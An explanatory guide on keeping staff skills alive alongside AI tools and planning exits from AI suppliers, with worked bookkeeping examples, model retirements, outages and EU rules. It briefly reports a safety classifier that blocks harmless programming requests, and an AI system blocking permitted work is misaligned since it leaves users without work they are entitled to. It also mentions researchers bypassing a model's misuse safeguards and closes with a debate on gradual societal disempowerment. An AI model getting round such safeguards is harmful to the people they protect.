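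| Skill | When someone would need it | Time to rebuild | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up long columns by hand | Almost never | Days | Let it go |
| Writing payment reminders | In an outage, and they can usually wait | Days | Keep a few good letters as templates |
| Reconciling the ledger with the bank | Every month, to check the AI system's entries | Weeks | Do one month in each quarter by hand |
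| Pricing a hotel refit | For every large quotation and every unusual job | Years | Price some jobs unaided and train a successor |
| Recognising a dangerously ill child | Immediately, whenever the AI system is wrong | Years | Assess patients before consulting AI, and hold drills |

### What airlines do

Airlines have long dealt with this problem. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they regularly practise emergencies in a simulator. In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data found more manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow.

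Two simulator studies support the idea behind this advice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, but practice probably explains at least part of the difference.

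*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These difficulties are more relevant to office work, which is mostly thinking. A bookkeeper who types in invoices after an AI system has chosen the account for each one is not practising how to choose accounts, which is the part of the job that requires thought.

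It is unclear whether the FAA's advice has worked. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. Without that information, the FAA can't tell whether pilots followed its advice or whether the advice helped. Aviation therefore offers good reasons to practise, but it doesn't establish how much practice is needed.

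### Unaided work, training and drills

The simplest measure is to do some of the work without AI on a fixed schedule. In the earlier example, a quotation cost the joinery firm €40 by hand and €10 with AI and a check. If the estimator prices one in ten of her 200 yearly quotations by hand, the firm spends an extra €600 a year. Someone should choose these jobs at random, because people tend to pick easy ones when they choose their own.

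Working without AI may not preserve skill unless people also get feedback. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than most firms would consider, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall reflects a real loss of skill, switching the tool off on some days didn't prevent it. So the estimator should also check how good her unaided prices were, for example by comparing them with what the jobs finally cost.

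Working without AI can also harm the people the work serves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so an examination without it may be more likely to miss an adenoma. Where that is a concern, staff can practise on simulators or on recordings of past cases with known results.

Trying the task before consulting the AI system is often better, because the customer or patient still benefits from both attempts. The estimator writes down her own price and main assumptions, then opens the AI system's quotation and works out why the two differ. This takes longer than checking a finished draft, so she might do it for every large job and only a few small ones.

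Beginners should start by working without AI. An apprentice estimator could price 50 finished jobs by hand, with an experienced estimator correcting her work, and start using AI only when her prices are usually within an agreed margin of the real cost. The AI should then give hints and criticise her attempts before it produces a quotation for her. Every few months she would price several jobs alone, and the firm would judge her progress by those. No trial has tested this exact sequence at work, and the numbers are only a starting point, but the sequence follows the methods that worked best with students.

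Written procedures help with the parts of a job that people forget first, such as where the price lists are, which steps come in which order and who has to approve a discount, but they can't replace judgement. Bainbridge points out that no set of instructions covers every situation, and that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. A procedure should therefore include a few worked examples with the reasons for each decision. An up-to-date list of open jobs, kept outside the AI system, also helps anyone who takes over to know the state of the work.

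A drill shows whether these measures are working. Twice a year, the joinery firm could turn off its AI tools for half a day and have staff handle the usual work plus a few difficult cases, using only the written procedures. The difficult cases matter most because staff will have to deal with those alone. AI can help write them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to rehearse rare emergencies that trainee doctors might otherwise never see. The paper found little evidence so far on how much trainees learn this way, and an expert has to check each case.

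Serious mistakes are too rare to count in half a day, so the firm needs another way to measure changes in the estimator's skill. She could price ten finished jobs from the drawings alone and compare her figures with the real costs. Suppose she was typically 6% off before the firm had AI and is 12% off now. She then prices all her jobs by hand for a month and repeats the test with ten different finished jobs. If she is back near 6%, a little more regular practice is enough. If she isn't, she needs proper retraining, and until then the firm should have someone else check the AI system's large quotations.

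## Depending on a supplier and keeping a way out

A firm can have people who know how to work without AI but too few of them to do all the work. If its supplier has an outage, withdraws the product or triples the price, the firm needs another supplier, extra staff or customers who are willing to wait.

### How an optional tool becomes a necessary one

Suppose a practice with four bookkeepers starts using an AI system to read its clients' invoices. In the first month, anyone can go back to typing them in. Over the next two years, the practice moves its notes on each client into the supplier's product, in a format that no other program opens. The staff keep adjusting their instructions until the model produces the layout their accounting software imports. When two bookkeepers leave, the owner doesn't replace them. Clients who used to wait ten days for their monthly accounts now get them in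 three, and one client has promised its bank monthly figures on that schedule.

Each of these changes makes sense, and nobody ever decides to make the tool indispensable.

OpenAI's custom GPTs show how much work can end up in one supplier's format. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions, reference files and links to other software. OpenAI is replacing them with a new format called plugins. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with approved deferrals until February 2027.

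Creators can convert a custom GPT into a plugin, but enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the plugin may behave differently and that they have to share it with their colleagues again. They often also have to rebuild custom links to other software, according to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026). People who rely on someone else's public GPT are in a weaker position, because OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* doesn't guarantee them access to its replacement.

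### When an office can no longer go back

Dependence becomes irreversible when going back would take more time or money than the organisation has. A small office can estimate how close it is to that point by comparing the hours of manual work it would face each day without the tool with the hours its staff can work. The figures below for the bookkeeping practice are invented.

| Daily work | By hand | With AI, including checks |
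|---|---|---|
| 180 invoices | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 60 emails to clients | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 bank reconciliations | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Advice and phone calls | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 28 hours | 11 hours |

Each bookkeeper works seven hours a day, so the original four could just manage the 28 hours of daily work by hand. The two who remain have 14 hours, which is plenty with AI but only half of what they need without it.

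Temporary staff could do the work while the practice hires and trains permanent staff. Suppose hiring and training take 13 weeks (65 working days), a temporary bookkeeper costs €45 an hour, and the practice has €25,000 in reserve.

| Bookkeepers left | Missing hours per day | Cost of temporary staff for 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | €0 |
| 3 | 7 | €20,475 |
| 2 | 14 | €40,950 |

The practice could still afford to go back after the first bookkeeper left, but not after the second, because paying two bookkeepers would use up its reserve in about eight weeks.

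This estimate is optimistic because it assumes everyone can still work by hand as fast as before. If staff are out of practice and take 25% longer over the invoices, emails and reconciliations, going back costs about €38,000 even with three bookkeepers. The firm would also have to pay the new permanent salaries, which may be impossible if it has cut its prices since adopting AI.

Having a replacement tool changes the result more than anything else. If the practice could move to another supplier in two weeks, it would need temporary staff for only ten days, which would cost €6,300. It's worth redoing this calculation before letting an experienced employee go or promising a client faster work, because those changes are the hardest to reverse.

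### Outages and retirements

Outages are the most familiar interruption and usually the shortest. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers were unreliable for more than 12 hours before recovering the same day. At the worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the outage to a routine operating-system update that had disconnected many of its servers from the network.

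A full day without AI would leave the practice with a backlog that would take 14 hours to clear by hand. Once the AI system was back, clearing it would take about four hours of staff time. The two bookkeepers have three spare hours a day between them, so they would catch up in less than two days. They need a way to handle urgent jobs during the outage, but not a permanent replacement for the system.

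When a supplier retires a model, the change is permanent, but users usually get a warning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026 and announced in mid-September that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 14 October. Users had about four weeks to switch from a model that had been in ChatGPT for less than six months. The retirement went ahead on schedule. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's announcements, notes that it didn't affect the API, the connection through which other software uses the model.

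The notice OpenAI gives before retiring a ChatGPT model varies a lot. The Decoder (2026) reports 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had already withdrawn that model once and brought it back, partly because some paying users needed more time to move their work. More retirements will follow, since OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are two generations old (TechRadar, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, 2026).

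The API gives more warning before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. An office that has automated an important task is therefore usually better off running it through the API, although it may need a programmer to set this up.

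When an API model shuts down, any program that still requests it gets an error. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't redirect these requests to a newer model, and that versions customers have trained further on their own examples stop working the same day. The recommended replacement may also cost more. Suppose an office uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents, with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month. At the prices TecAdmin lists, switching to the recommended replacement would raise its monthly bill from $45 to $150. If GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper new model, did the job well enough, the bill would be $15.

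When a supplier retires a model, the practical problem is finding everything that depends on it. Before OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from its coding agent, Codex, in August 2026, it told customers to update default settings, saved preferences, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are the easiest to forget because nobody is watching when they fail. An office should keep a list of its automated tasks and the model each one uses, and make one person responsible for reading the supplier's notices every week.

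### Sudden withdrawal

A supplier can also lose the right to offer its product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

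That evening, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting every minute. It got a normal reply just before 6:58 p.m. California time. At 6:59 it got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after suspending it. Customers who could use Opus 4.8 had an alternative from the same supplier throughout. If the bookkeeping practice lost its only AI system for the 12 working days in that period, 168 hours of manual work would be left undone, and the two bookkeepers would need more than three weeks to catch up afterwards.

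An office can't rely on getting a warning before a model is withdrawn, or on the model coming back. The suspension came only three days after Fable 5 launched, so few firms can have come to depend on it. Waiting a few months before building important work around a new model avoids some of this risk and gives the office time to test the model properly.

### When two suppliers fall out

Many AI products run on another company's model, so a customer can lose access because of a dispute it has no part in. Cursor, the programming tool in the PocketOS case, offered models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply any new ones. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX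 would respect its terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

Developers had 11 weeks to prepare. They also could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date (Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)).

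In September, nobody outside the two companies could have known how the dispute would end, though anyone who switched tools before it ended might feel they had wasted their time. A sensible response to a notice like this is to set up and test a replacement early, then wait until shortly before the deadline to switch. Before buying an AI product, a firm should also ask whose model it runs on and whether it would still work with a different one.

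### A different model behind the same name

Changes are hardest to notice when the product keeps the same name. The Decoder describes an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made its answers easier to read, with fewer long bulleted lists. OpenAI also removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text, from the model. Most people would welcome fewer long lists, but if an office used a program to copy each bullet point into a spreadsheet row, some rows might have stopped appearing.

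Fable 5 also returned from its suspension with a stricter classifier, a separate AI system that blocks potentially dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Some model names are aliases, which are labels that the supplier can attach to different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can often request a dated version instead, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which should stay the same until the supplier shuts it down. Users of a chat app usually can't do this.

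The best protection is to rerun a fixed set of past jobs with known results, as described earlier for updates. A supplier may not announce a change, so the office should do this on a schedule, for example on the first Monday of each month, and whenever the output starts to look different.

### What to keep outside the supplier's product

An exit plan is a tested way to continue the work without a given supplier or tool. It starts with having the data. The office should keep its records in open formats, which many programs can read, such as CSV for tables and plain text for notes. It should also use open formats for its instructions to the AI system, its test jobs and their correct results.

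It is easy to forget to keep a separate copy of test jobs because suppliers offer convenient places to store them. Vaughan (2026) lists three OpenAI tools with end dates in the autumn of 2026. The tool for testing models was to become read-only on 31 October, and those for building agents and storing instructions were to close on 30 November. A firm that kept its only test jobs in the testing tool would have had to copy them out at the same time as it needed them to choose a replacement.

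CSV is an open format, but it loses formulas, colours and links between sheets. If a spreadsheet depends on these, the office should export the original file as well.

Someone should export everything once a month, open the export in a different program and check it as carefully as a restored backup. An unchecked export may contain only the names of attachments, not the files, or stop after the first 10,000 rows. Monthly exports also matter because there may be little time to make a final one. For example, when employees have to give up a personal ChatGPT workspace to join their employer's, OpenAI gives them seven days to copy their conversations.

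### A second supplier

The office should then test another supplier's product on its own work. The bookkeeping practice could run the same 50 past invoices through both products, including faint scans and foreign currencies, and compare the results with the correct entries. It also needs to check that the accounting software can import the second product's output. A two-week switch becomes realistic if the practice has done all this in advance, signed a contract and settled the data protection questions.

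Two suppliers can fail at the same time if they depend on the same third company. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users because both relied on Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and speeds up their traffic. According to Cloudflare's report, a change in database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors, and the software crashed because the file exceeded a size limit. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. An office that paid for both products as a precaution could have lost both for the morning.

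Shared cloud services create the same problem. Many AI companies rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and two products with different names may run on the same model. Buying one model through several clouds helps if one cloud fails, but not if the model itself is suspended. Anthropic offers Fable 5 on all three clouds, and the June suspension applied everywhere. The office should ask each supplier which model, cloud and network services it uses, and which country's jurisdiction it operates under. If both suppliers are American, one government order could affect both.

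Models from different companies also make many of the same errors, as described earlier, so a second supplier protects you much better against losing access than against wrong results.

### A model you can run yourself

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A copy on the office's own computer is the strongest protection against withdrawal and hidden changes, because the supplier can't switch it off and the model stays the same until someone replaces the file.

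The main limit on running a model on your own computer is memory. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, which are commonly compressed to half a byte each. At that size, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, plus some working space, so it can run on a good desktop computer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs equipment that few small offices would buy. An office can rent such equipment from a hosting company. It then depends on a supplier again, but this supplier is easier to replace because other hosts can run the same model file.

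Small models are usually less accurate, and someone has to install and maintain the software. One might read ordinary invoices well but write poor emails, which would still make it useful to the practice. If the model kept invoice work to three hours a day while the staff did everything else by hand, the total workload would fall from 28 hours a day to 19. The two bookkeepers would be five hours short each day instead of 14, and 13 weeks of temporary help would cost about €14,600, which the practice can afford.

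### A manual fallback and a date for review

The manual fallback should start with a list of urgent tasks, the longest acceptable delay for each and the person who does it. During an outage, the two bookkeepers might run payroll, make payments due that day and answer urgent calls, while routine invoices wait. The practice should also tell its clients now that accounts may take ten days in an emergency, and put this in new contracts, because manual work might not meet a promise of three days without exceptions.

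The plan needs a review date, since staff, workloads and products change. Every three months is reasonable, because OpenAI can remove a model from ChatGPT within six months of its release. The owner should also review the plan when a bookkeeper resigns, or when the supplier changes its prices, changes owner or announces that it will retire a model.

For the bookkeeping practice, the costs might look like this.

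| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly exports in open formats | 12 hours | Saves the data but doesn't do the work |
| Second supplier, tested twice a year | €600 and 16 hours | May share a cloud or a fault with the first |
| Own model | A few thousand euros at the start, plus maintenance | Less accurate on difficult work |
| Manual fallback, practised twice a year | 14 hours | Covers only urgent tasks |
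| Review every three months | 8 hours | Can't predict a sudden withdrawal |

Without its own model, the practice would spend 50 hours and €600 a year on a way out, or €2,850 in total if an hour is worth €45. The AI system saves it 17 hours a day, worth about €168,000 over 220 working days, before the cost of the tool. The way out would cost less than 2% of that, which is cheap insurance. A person who uses AI only to draft letters needs much less, perhaps a folder of good templates and a free account with another supplier.

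### What European law requires

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and write a plan for moving its data and work to another supplier or back in-house, then test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

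DORA also makes financial firms consider concentration risk before they sign, for example whether a supplier would be hard to replace or whether they already rely on it for other services. DORA doesn't cover a bookkeeping practice, but a bank that hires one may ask it similar questions. The law's list is a good template for any firm, but a plan based on it can look complete and still depend on an alternative that nobody has tried with real work.

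Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given business customers the right to switch suppliers of cloud services, including software that runs over the internet, which probably covers most business AI subscriptions. The supplier can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has up to 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Afterwards, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all, though a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early may still apply. The rules have exceptions for some custom-built services, and the European Commission proposed more in November 2025, so firms should check the current text.

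These rights help with data but not with the loss of a model. The supplier has to hand over what the customer put in and what the service produced for them, but it can keep its trade secrets, including the model. The law doesn't stop a supplier from retiring a model, and it doesn't ensure that another one will behave the same way. A practice whose money runs out in eight weeks also can't wait seven months. The right to switch is useful mainly to firms that have a second supplier ready.

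### Could a whole society lose its way back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small, reasonable steps could make a whole society's dependence on AI irreversible. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply more of these, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, and those that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might listen less to voters, who would then find it harder to change how those companies operate. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Critics reply that people could use AI systems to watch institutions and defend their own interests, as long as the systems do what their users ask, and that voters and owners would still have the legal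 power to change course. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. The bookkeeping practice shows that the basic mechanism is realistic, since nobody there chose to lose the ability to go back. But a society can do things that a small firm can't, such as paying to keep essential skills alive or requiring every bank to have an exit plan. It is uncertain whether a society would act in time, and nobody has a good way to measure how close one is to irreversible dependence.
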